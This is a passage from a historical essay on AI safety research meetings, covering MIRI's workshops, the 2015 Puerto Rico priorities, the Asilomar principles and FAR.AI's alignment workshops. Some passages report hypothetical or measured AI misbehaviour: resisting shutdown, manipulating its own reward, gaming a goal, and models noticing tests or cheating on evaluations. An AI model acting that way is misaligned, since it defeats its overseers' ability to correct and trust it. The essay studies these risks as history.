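Soares argued that such basic gaps would matter whatever kind of AI people built. But MIRI kept only the problems on which it could immediately "do productive mathematical research". An idea can support productive mathematics and still be wrong, as the comma-less genetic code was. In 2016, Soares acknowledged that he did not expect advanced AI to be based on logic. He said MIRI studied uncertainty about logical sentences mainly because "there already exists a large body of theory and machinery" for handling them. He saw the Löbian obstacle as a symptom of a wider ignorance about how any system can reason about itself.

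Yudkowsky had worked on early versions of many of these problems between 2003 and 2009, so MIRI's preference for them did not originate with the workshop guests, though the guests may have reinforced it. The April 2013 workshop was partly a test of which problems this group could solve, and most guests with a PhD were mathematicians. People with a background in experimental machine learning might have found other problems tractable.

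In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell called a meeting with MIRI because he doubted its strategy. Two other critics took part: Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science student who had been at the April workshop, and Dario Amodei, then a Stanford biophysicist and later a co-founder of Anthropic. According to MIRI's transcript, Muehlhauser said that technical work attracted more intelligent people and more attention from academics than strategy research did. Steinhardt replied that people have different skills and that he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best ones for this problem.

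Their main disagreement was about testing. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could make AI systems very robust and logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky answered with the hypothetical example of an AI that makes people happy because happiness makes them smile. It could pass thousands of tests and then, once powerful enough, fill the world with artificial smiling faces. No test would have revealed this, because the AI had never had the power to do it. Steinhardt and Amodei found the example implausible because they thought an AI with such a brittle goal would fail in more ordinary ways long before it became dangerous.

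They also disagreed about how to involve other researchers. According to a summary MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt and Amodei thought academics could take a problem described in plain English and formalise it themselves. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on this, and thought MIRI had to at least half solve a problem before handing it over. Under his plan, the people who already attended MIRI's workshops would decide what the problem was. In a later conversation, which MIRI (2014) paraphrased, Steinhardt said cultural distance might be a bigger obstacle than any difference in reasoning. He would have started with the harm that badly engineered autonomous systems can do. Muehlhauser had once written a draft along those lines, but said some people weren't excited by it.

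### The funder's reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder that Karnofsky by then directed, organised the most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five recent results it thought especially good. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors, reviewed the work. The outside academics did not see the result on logical induction, which was still confidential. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

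Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in a theorem prover. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

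One outside reviewer wrote that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer admitted to having read the papers only quickly. As an example of better research, an adviser cited a recent correction to Q-learning, a common method for training AI systems by reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and correcting this also improved performance. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but said that machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI.

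Another adviser doubted that the Löbian obstacle would ever matter, because real agents will use rules of thumb and only sometimes logic. Soares agreed that they would, but replied that a rule of thumb that approximates a faulty method will probably be faulty too. He thought the deeper disagreement was about how hard it would be to align very intelligent systems without understanding the principles on which they reason. He was also more inclined than the advisers to think that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

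These reviews were not fully independent of the workshops. Two of the four advisers, Christiano and Steinhardt, had attended the April 2013 workshop, as had Dewey. Open Philanthropy partly allowed for this by concentrating on newer papers, which Christiano had not collaborated on. Christiano was the most favourable adviser, perhaps because he understood the work best, as Open Philanthropy suggested, or because he had helped to start it. The outside academics had no such connection, but few of them knew why MIRI cared about the problems. Soares had predicted lukewarm reviews for this reason, putting a 60% chance on "meh" for one of the papers.

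In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The funder had become more favourable largely because of one very positive review of logical induction, by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical. However, it now saw a better case that MIRI's research had a small but real chance of proving extremely valuable, especially since the work differed so much from other research on AI safety.

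### Secrecy, policy and ILIAD

MIRI had begun to widen its agenda before the reviews were finished. In May 2016 it announced a second programme, on machine learning, and from August it held four workshops for people with a machine learning background. Some early guests had also moved towards machine learning. By November 2017 Christiano was at OpenAI and had his own research programme, and MIRI held a workshop on how that programme related to agent foundations. Jan Leike, who attended workshops in 2013 and 2015, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The workshops may have helped to bring such people into the field, though most of the methods they later used had little to do with Löb's theorem.

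In November 2018 MIRI announced it would no longer publish most new research by default, partly out of concern that its results might speed up the development of dangerous AI. This made its work even harder for outsiders to evaluate. Two years later, its leaders said the main research directions they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Those directions were separate from the older work on agent foundations, so their failure is not direct evidence against that work.

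In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, who by then ran the institute, announced a turn to policy and public communication. One reader welcomed the change and agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time at the current rate of AI progress. But the reader wondered whether MIRI's staff could do such different work, since MIRI had probably recruited them for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment. MIRI had used its workshops to find mathematicians, and the new strategy needed people with different skills.

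The advisers' warning about deep learning looks correct a decade later, now that the leading AI systems are neural networks. Soares had hoped that MIRI's research might change which kind of AI came first, but it did not. Still, the success of neural networks does not refute his other argument, that people cannot safely rely on very intelligent systems whose reasoning they do not understand.

Other groups have continued the mathematical work. ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, met in Berkeley in 2024 and again in 2025, each time with more than 100 people. Its organisers invited speakers and selected other participants from applicants, much as MIRI had done from 2013. The meetings were about five times the size of MIRI's largest workshops, and they also covered subjects closer to current AI, such as singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study what neural networks learn.

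Some researchers still work on tiling agents, but even people sympathetic to the research still disagree about how much the Löbian obstacle matters. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join one such project, thought the obstacle was important for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence. However, they would have been more excited about systems whose highest level of learning stays fixed while everything below it improves, because proving that such systems behave well might be easier.

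## The Puerto Rico conference and its research priorities, 2015

MIRI's workshops had mostly attracted young mathematicians, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in Boston in 2014, wanted the people who ran AI research. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it brought about 80 guests to San Juan, Puerto Rico, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Elon Musk. By mid-January nearly all the guests had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk had promised the institute $10 million to fund the research.

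The Future of Life Institute did not announce the conference until it was over. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. They called this the Chatham House Rule, but it is stricter, because the Rule lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not say who said it. The programme and many speakers' slides are now public, but there is no public transcript of the discussions.

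The programme opened with a three-hour overview, followed by a three-hour session on each of four themes. The first three sessions covered jobs and the economy, when and how people might build human-level AI, and a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more intelligent successors. The last session, on law and ethics, was on the morning everyone left. Guests spent the early afternoons in small groups on the beach.

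### The guests

Four of the eleven scientists on the organising committee worked for Google, which had bought DeepMind a year earlier. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helped pay for the meeting. He had co-founded both the institute and its partner, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) and the names under the group photograph give a fairly complete list of who came. Eleven guests worked for Google or DeepMind, including Google's general counsel and one of its public policy managers. About twenty belonged to four small organisations concerned with catastrophic risks: the institute itself, CSER, MIRI, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. About fifteen were academic AI researchers or their students. The others included a few economists, two law professors, several philosophers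 and psychologists, and some technology investors.

None of the biographies lists a current job in government, a trade union or a civil rights organisation, though one of the law professors had recently run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The session on the economy therefore discussed how to limit harm to workers with no workers' representative present. Every employer was in North America or Europe, and the participants included no sociologists or historians of technology.

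Some absences among AI researchers are also surprising in retrospect. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known pioneers of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), all signed the letter, but none appears among the guests. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who was then at Google, did attend.

### What existed before the meeting

A longer document on research priorities accompanied the letter, and some accounts present it as a result of the discussions. CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, wrote that week that the conference had "resulted in" a set of priorities. Conn (2015) wrote in the institute's review of its year, *2015*, that the document had "emerged as the key product of the conference".

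At least some of the text was written before the conference. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), in its version of 23 January 2015, lists three people who wrote the first draft. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark was an MIT physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute. Their bibliography includes a website they consulted on 27 November 2014, five weeks before the guests arrived. A Future of Humanity Institute staff record (2015) lists someone's role at the conference as organiser and "technical agenda author", which also suggests that the organisers brought a text.

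Another clue is a joke that appears in both the programme and the priorities document, with different numbers. In the programme's description of the law session, the joke is that if self-driving cars halved traffic deaths, their makers would get thousands of lawsuits instead of thousands of thank-you notes.

The guests could still have changed the draft. The drafters thank 17 people for feedback, 15 of whom were in Puerto Rico, but do not say what any of them changed or when. The other two, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT, do not appear in the biographies or the photograph, so some of the advice probably came from outside the meeting. Later revisions are easier to trace, and most were small. The journal version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), keeps the main headings but adds a question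 about whether terrorists would favour autonomous weapons and a conclusion that rejects the description of the agenda as "anti-AI".

The letter circulated at the conference, according to a guest's record from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), and Conn reports that essentially everyone had signed by the end. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 signatories on 11 January, and most of those it named had been in Puerto Rico. More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

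The conference therefore probably contributed more signatures than ideas, though the signatures may have mattered a great deal. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the institute's announcement of its grants, that Musk decided to donate when he saw how widely AI researchers agreed. But Musk was already an adviser to CSER and had warned publicly about AI before the conference, so he might have funded such research anyway, though perhaps not through this institute or on this scale.

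### Verification, validity, security and control

The Future of Life Institute's short, mild letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, recommends more research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It does not mention superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or human extinction. Yudkowsky and LeCun could both sign it, although they disagreed sharply about how dangerous AI was likely to be.

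The priorities document is more specific. Its short-term part covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The economic questions include which jobs AI will automate first and whether a basic income would help. The legal and ethical questions include who is liable for a self-driving car's accidents, whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be enforced, and how to protect privacy. For computer science, Russell and his co-authors distinguish four ways a system might fail, and use the same four as headings for long-term research.

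| Term | Aim | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a system meets its formal requirements | Prove that a robot acts correctly, given what it knows | Prove the same of a system that repeatedly rewrites itself |
| Validity | Make sure that meeting the requirements does not cause unwanted behaviour | Give a cleaning robot the right goal | Stop a very capable system from manipulating its own reward |
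| Security | Prevent deliberate manipulation by outsiders | Remove bugs that attackers could exploit | Build "containers" for systems that might misbehave |
| Control | Let people intervene once the system is running | Hand a car back safely to its driver | Design systems that do not resist being switched off |

The difference between the first two matters because a correct proof can still be useless. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". The real environment may not satisfy φ, for example if the designers assumed dry roads and it snows. Or ψ may be the wrong requirement. Russell's textbook has the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can meet that goal by repeatedly emptying its dust container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The designers should have asked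 for a clean floor, but no proof could have revealed this, because nobody had formally specified what they really wanted.

Long-term control is difficult for a related reason. A system that is trying to complete a task has an incentive to avoid being switched off, since it cannot complete the task afterwards, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. The document calls for research on "corrigible" systems, which lack this tendency, and suggests that people could design goals that do not reward resisting shutdown.

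Much of the long-term part came from MIRI. The document describes the Löbian obstacle under verification, lists decision theory and uncertainty about mathematics under validity, and cites several reports that MIRI had issued in 2014. The Puerto Rico conference brought MIRI's research problems to a far larger audience, in a list that also included privacy and legal liability for self-driving cars. That breadth probably made the list easier to sign, since a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could endorse the short-term part.

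To justify long-term research, the authors compare it to home insurance. A modest premium is worth paying even if a fire is unlikely, provided the chance is not negligible. But an insurer pays if the house burns down, whereas research may not help. If p is the probability that dangerously capable AI arrives, q the probability that the research then prevents a loss L, and c its cost, the research is worthwhile when

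p × q × L > c

The document argues that p is not negligible, because eminent scientists have wrongly ruled out new technologies before, as the physicist Ernest Rutherford did in 1933 when he dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". The document offers much less evidence about q, and in 2015 researchers had hardly any systems on which to test such work.

### The grants

Grant applications opened on 22 January, less than three weeks after the conference ended, according to Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), defined verification, validity, security and control in almost the same words as the priorities document. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. It also gave priority to research that would still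 be useful if AI greatly surpassed its current abilities, so the competition favoured long-term research more than the priorities document had.

Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July the institute chose 37 projects and planned to give them about $7 million, of which Musk provided about $6 million. Open Philanthropy contributed another $1,186,000 because it thought some good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

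The winning projects closely matched the document's priorities. Three tried to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, which the document had suggested as a way to avoid giving an AI system the wrong goal. Others dealt with self-modifying systems, human control of weapons, and the economic effects of AI. At least a dozen of the winning researchers had been in Puerto Rico, including Russell, Christiano, and Fallenstein of MIRI. Many of the guests therefore helped to shape or endorse an agenda and then received money to pursue it. This does not show favouritism, since the organisers had tried to invite the people who would do such work.

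The main gap was deep learning, which Open Philanthropy described as somewhat under-represented among the funded projects. It suspected that small budgets had discouraged some leading applicants. Another reason may be that the priorities document mentions neural networks in only one sentence, about earlier attempts to verify them. This looks like a blind spot in the agenda, since deep learning had already transformed image and speech recognition. Some of the document's other questions do apply to neural networks, such as whether a concept that a system has learned will still work in radically new circumstances.

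Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives a mixed assessment. Dewey thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Eight grants had gone to individuals or organisations in the effective altruism community that might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers relabelling their existing work as AI safety without changing it. The projects cost about $60,000 a year on average, less than Open Philanthropy would expect to pay for one graduate student.

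Dewey was not a neutral judge. He had helped write the priorities and run the grants competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff reviewed the assessment before it appeared. He also had little confidence in his ratings, because he had not studied the projects in depth. The assessment is more useful for its account of indirect effects. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then got language similar to the letter's into one of the foundation's calls for proposals. This gave researchers who had never heard of the conference a reason to work on its agenda.

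### The sceptical panel of 2008–09

Six years earlier, another selected group had been much less worried about superintelligence. In 2008 Horvitz, then president of AAAI, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, almost all established AI researchers. It asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", and so presented public worry as part of the problem.

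The panel's members worked by email and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly because it had hosted the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. One subgroup wanted AI researchers to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to direct attention to nearer problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they felt less urgency than the biologists had in 1975 because AI researchers openly described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing.

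Five members of the panel came to Puerto Rico: Selman, Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and David Parkes. Three more, including Horvitz, are among the letter's prominent signatories. At least eight of the 25 panel members therefore supported both efforts, so a new guest list alone cannot explain why they now called for the research.

According to the slides for his conference talk, *Intelligence Explosion* (Selman), Selman thought opinion had changed mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. AI researchers had spent decades developing methods for planning and reasoning that relied on someone supplying a description of the world. Neural networks could now provide one, because researchers had several orders of magnitude more data and computing power than in the 1980s. Few had predicted this, and many had given up on neural networks. Selman thought progress was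 accelerating dramatically, but he saw no consensus among AI researchers about what to do.

Horvitz had also returned to the subject before the Puerto Rico meeting. In 2014 he helped to start a long-running study at Stanford University, whose topics included the loss of control of AI systems. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study back to the AAAI panel. The study's launch suggests that progress in AI, or the growing public debate about it, would have put the subject back on mainstream researchers' agenda even without the Future of Life Institute.

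The guest list still affected how the subject returned in 2015. Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and the panel found them too alarmist. None of the panel's members came from MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2015 about a quarter of the guests came from organisations that gave such warnings, and two of those guests, Dewey and Tegmark, had helped write the priorities. Without these organisations, the document would probably have contained far less about self-modifying systems and resistance to being switched off.

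The two groups' conclusions were also more similar than they appear. The 2009 panel had agreed that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable. The priorities document quotes that recommendation, along with the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Someone could have held the panel's view in 2009 and signed the letter in 2015 without changing their mind about superintelligence. The letter's long list of signatures is good evidence that AI researchers thought safety research was respectable, but it is a poor guide to how many of them feared losing control of AI.

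### The Asilomar AI Principles, 2017

The institute held a larger conference at Asilomar in January 2017, after a two-day workshop for its grant winners. The workshop's sessions show how the agenda had developed. Verification and control had sessions, as in the priorities document, but no session was named after security. Value learning, or how AI systems can find out what people want, had been a small part of long-term validity and now had its own session.

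The main conference at Asilomar produced a list of principles for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), its staff condensed opinions from published reports into a list and revised it after surveying the guests. At the conference, small groups rewrote some of the principles and proposed others, sometimes with several competing versions. The institute then surveyed everyone again and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

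The threshold was so high that a principle would fail if 11 of every 100 participants declined to support it. This favours uncontroversial statements. One principle, for instance, says that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. By contrast, an open letter that the institute published in 2015 called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it.

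In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) approved of the principles' aims but found them "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". As their title suggests, they wanted a much wider public to take part. A related objection is that principles written by researchers and companies make self-regulation look sufficient and leave the public to accept or reject a finished list.

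Some of the critics attended. According to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), Maynard was a guest, as were Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who were both critical of the AI industry. The heads of civil liberties and arms campaigns also spoke, which was an improvement on Puerto Rico. But these guests were a small minority among researchers, executives and donors, and the staff had written the first list before anyone arrived.

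Even some supporters had doubts about the emphasis. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle against assuming any upper limit on what AI could do. But he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorism. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) accepted that AI would transform human life, and for that reason thought it was much too narrow to require transparency only when AI caused harm or helped to decide court cases. Bill Hibbard had been in Puerto Rico but is not among the guests Conn names for 2017.

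## Alignment workshops and their critics since 2023

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 80 machine-learning researchers met in San Francisco for the first Alignment Workshop. Researchers from leading AI companies and universities organised it, and FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, now runs the series. Four of the seven main speakers named in FAR.AI's *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* had been guests at earlier meetings. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Jan Leike had attended MIRI's workshops, and Christiano and Ilya Sutskever had attended the Puerto Rico meeting. But by 2023 alignment had paid teams at several companies, dedicated funders and training programmes, so a workshop was one of many things that could influence the field's agenda.

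### How FAR.AI chooses guests and speakers

FAR.AI's *Past Events* lists eight Alignment Workshops up to July 2026. Five took place just before or around a large machine-learning conference in the same city. Researchers can express interest in attending, and FAR.AI decides whom to invite. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (Lim, 2026) describes the form for the March 2026 London meeting, which asked about applicants' experience, goals and the people they hoped to meet. Lim, a physicist new to AI safety, was on a fellowship that accepted fewer than 1% of its applicants, yet only about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop got an invitation. FAR.AI could therefore compare the later work of the people it accepted with that of the people it rejected.

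Small programme committees have helped to plan the recent meetings. Through these committees, employees of the companies that build the leading models help to choose who speaks about the risks of those models. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, served on the committees for Vienna, San Diego and London, but the other members changed each time. *Vienna Alignment Workshop* names a researcher from Google DeepMind and a co-founder of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. *London Alignment Workshop* lists another DeepMind researcher, an academic and the head of a policy group. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists members from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the founder of a group that promotes public participation in AI. Four of that committee's five members also gave talks. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* lists two academics, one from South Korea and one from China.

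FAR.AI posts recordings of the talks and a written summary of each meeting. The summaries cover each speaker's arguments and contain no joint statement. Lim found the conversations between talks, which the recordings do not include, more valuable than the talks.

### What the workshops discussed

Four subjects come up at nearly every meeting. Oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Robustness concerns how well a model's safeguards withstand attack, and governance covers laws and standards. Later programmes added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and AI control, which tries to limit the damage a system can do even if it is working against its developers.

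| Date | Place | Participants | Prominent topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | San Francisco | 80 | Takeover by misaligned AI, supervising hard tasks, interpretability |
| December 2023 | New Orleans | 149 | Oversight, interpretability, robustness, governance |
| July 2024 | Vienna | 129 | Guaranteed Safe AI, robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities |
| October 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | 160 | Threat models, safety cases, monitoring, interpretability |
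| April 2025 | Singapore | More than 150 | Robustness, control, governance |
| December 2025 | San Diego | More than 300 | Safety cases, control, cybersecurity, benchmarks |
| March 2026 | London | More than 200 | Interpretability, oversight, evaluation, governance |
| July 2026 | Seoul | Nearly 200 | Reliability, evaluation, open-weight models, governance |

The largest change is from predictions about future systems to tests of existing ones. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a talk on why safety would be hard to measure if models understood their own situation. That December in New Orleans, Owain Evans warned that future models might cheat on evaluations, although even GPT-4 still struggled with the reasoning this would require (Tan, 2024, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*). Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research reported that the rate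 at which models noticed they were being tested had risen from 1–2% in one Claude model to 20.6% in experimental ones (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). The workshops discussed the problem before anyone could study it properly, but it became a higher priority because the models changed.

One topic, "Guaranteed Safe AI", does seem to owe its name to a small meeting. In April 2024 FAR.AI held a separate workshop in Berkeley for AI scientists who wanted quantitative guarantees that a system is safe. FAR.AI says they had "independently converged" on this aim before they came. They went on to write a position paper using the name, and three months later *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) listed it as a topic. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had already presented the idea in New Orleans before the Berkeley meeting. The name did not last long as a main topic. *Bay Area Alignment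 Workshop 2024* (2024) does not include it among the themes for October, and the closest thing to it in San Diego was a short talk by Max Tegmark on provably safe AI.

An organiser can also shape an agenda by summarising a workshop. Gleave opened the London workshop by arguing that AI safety mainly lacks a clear standard of the kind civil and nuclear engineers use. Four months later, FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) found a common demand for reliable measurements and enforceable standards in a day of talks on topics from neural geometry to Chinese open-source models. It concedes that one could mistake the programme for "a survey of unrelated problems". Several talks did address the theme directly. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton reported that AI agents had become steadily more accurate in his tests but hardly more reliable. Other talks fit the theme less well, and people who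 read only the summary will come away with Gleave's framing.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore held a conference on 26 April 2025, three days after FAR.AI's workshop there, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, officials from several governments, and a sizeable group from Chinese universities and institutes, which had not been represented at the Puerto Rico conference ten years earlier. The Singapore conference's agenda resembles the workshop's, as might be expected, since at least nine of the workshop's speakers also contributed to the conference's report.

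A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft, and two of its members, Tegmark and Stuart Russell, had also drafted the Puerto Rico priorities. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), the committee based the draft on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chaired, and on other recent lists of priorities. The paper names thirteen such lists, three of them from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All participants received the draft and commented on it over several rounds, in writing and in person. The paper mentions no vote, and no threshold like the 90% that the Future of Life Institute required at Asilomar in 2017.

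*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, on SCAI's conference website, states that the document aims "to demonstrate substantial consensus" on which research matters. Organisers with that aim have a reason to leave out whatever participants disagree about. The participants did disagree. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some experts consider losing control of AI within the next several years implausible, while others think it likely.

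The 2025 text sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. It does not rank them, despite the word "priorities" in its title. The second area keeps the Puerto Rico document's distinction between meeting a specification and having the right one. The main new idea is "areas of mutual interest", or research that rivals can share with little disadvantage to themselves. The text compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but exchange safety information. Examples in AI include ways to measure risk and the thresholds at which a company should stop and act.

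Song and colleagues left out research on AI policy and concentrated on general-purpose systems, though they said that technical solutions were necessary but not sufficient. The Puerto Rico priorities had covered law, economics and self-driving cars, so the later agenda is narrower in subject, even though its participants came from more countries.

A second conference, in May 2026, revised the text. All eight members of the first committee returned, and six others joined them, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a ranking by singling out three needs: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) safer, and testing systems that resist oversight. It also makes society's resilience to AI failures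 a fourth main area, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. In 2025, resilience had been the last subsection of the third area.

The agenda still excludes policy research, although its own evidence suggests that such research matters a great deal. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. On AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, they consider the science fairly mature and say that the remaining obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. The agenda's aims depend on knowing how to get companies to do this, but the organisers deliberately left that question out, as Berg and Singer say the Asilomar organisers did with ethics and law in 1975. A separate report on AI agents from the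 same 2026 conference partly fills the gap by comparing rules and industry practice.

### Safety and fairness researchers at Stanford

AI safety researchers had long had little contact with those who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. In November 2023, Stanford University and the Australian National University invited both groups to a two-day workshop. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports that the philosopher Seth Lazar, one of the organisers, argued that "safety" is a goal somebody has to define, and that defining it requires both technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power in society. Other speakers said that most alignment research lacked that understanding. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, objected that alignment research assumes a single set of human wishes for AI to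 match, although people disagree about what those wishes are. Marie-Therese Png, of Oxford, added that power also affects what counts as a risk, and that assessments of AI often leave out people in the Global South, including the low-paid workers on whom developers rely.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion from inside technical AI safety. He and Simon Zhuang had proved a result about systems that pursue an incomplete goal. Suppose, for illustration, that three people each care about one feature of a system. The features, in amounts a, b and c, share a fixed budget:

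a + b + c = 12

Let the total benefit be log₂ a + log₂ b + log₂ c, so a loss hurts someone more the less they have left. The designers forget the third person, and the system therefore maximises only log₂ a + log₂ b.

| a | b | c | Score the system maximises | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 5.12 | 2.80 |
| 5.99 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 5.17 | −0.48 |

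Taking from c always raises the score, so nothing in the score makes the system stop. The score hardly improves after the third row, while the total benefit falls without limit as c approaches zero. The third person ends up much worse off than at the start. Hadfield-Menell concluded that the standard argument for worrying about AI safety is also an argument for including more people in AI development.

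Participants pointed out that the proof assumes the features are independent. If looking after a or b also helped c, the conclusion might not follow. The people a system's goal takes into account may also differ from the people who attend a meeting. Developers could provide for someone who did not attend, as long as they knew what that person wanted.

Two experiments presented at Stanford suggest that developers often do not know. At Google DeepMind, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel held focus groups with members of four marginalised groups in the United States, and the resulting rules for AI differed in important ways from those that developers had written. Deep Ganguli, of Anthropic, described a similar project in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on them, and these also differed significantly from Anthropic's own. Ganguli's team then trained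 one model on each set. The models differed much less than the rules did, at least on what the team measured. They performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

### How the community spreads its ideas

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, opened the Stanford workshop with a study of the AI safety community. Ahmed and colleagues describe the community as an epistemic culture, with its "own terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims" and close ties to effective altruism and the rationalists. This resembles what Fleck meant by a thought collective.

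According to Valenzuela and Harding, Ahmed's project found that the community maintains itself in four ways. The first is web forums such as LessWrong and online career advice from organisations such as 80,000 Hours. The second is forecasts of AI progress, which motivate the research and attract recruits, especially when AI advances faster than forecast. The third is research papers, which Ahmed considered the most important, and the fourth is large prizes for work on particular problems, which matter least.

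Ahmed's list does not include workshops. If Ahmed is right, a newcomer in the early 2020s was more likely to pick up the field's assumptions from a forum or a careers adviser than from a meeting. The Alignment Forum, a stricter offshoot of LessWrong, even works partly like a journal, since moderators decide who may post. This is evidence that workshops were not the main way the field's ideas spread.

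It says less about where those ideas came from. MIRI's workshops helped produce some of the papers that newcomers later read online. Private meetings leave fewer traces than forums do, so a study of the community's public activity could easily underrate their influence. But many of the research problems MIRI worked on were older than its workshops, and Yudkowsky publicised them largely through his own writing on the web.

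### The charge of insularity

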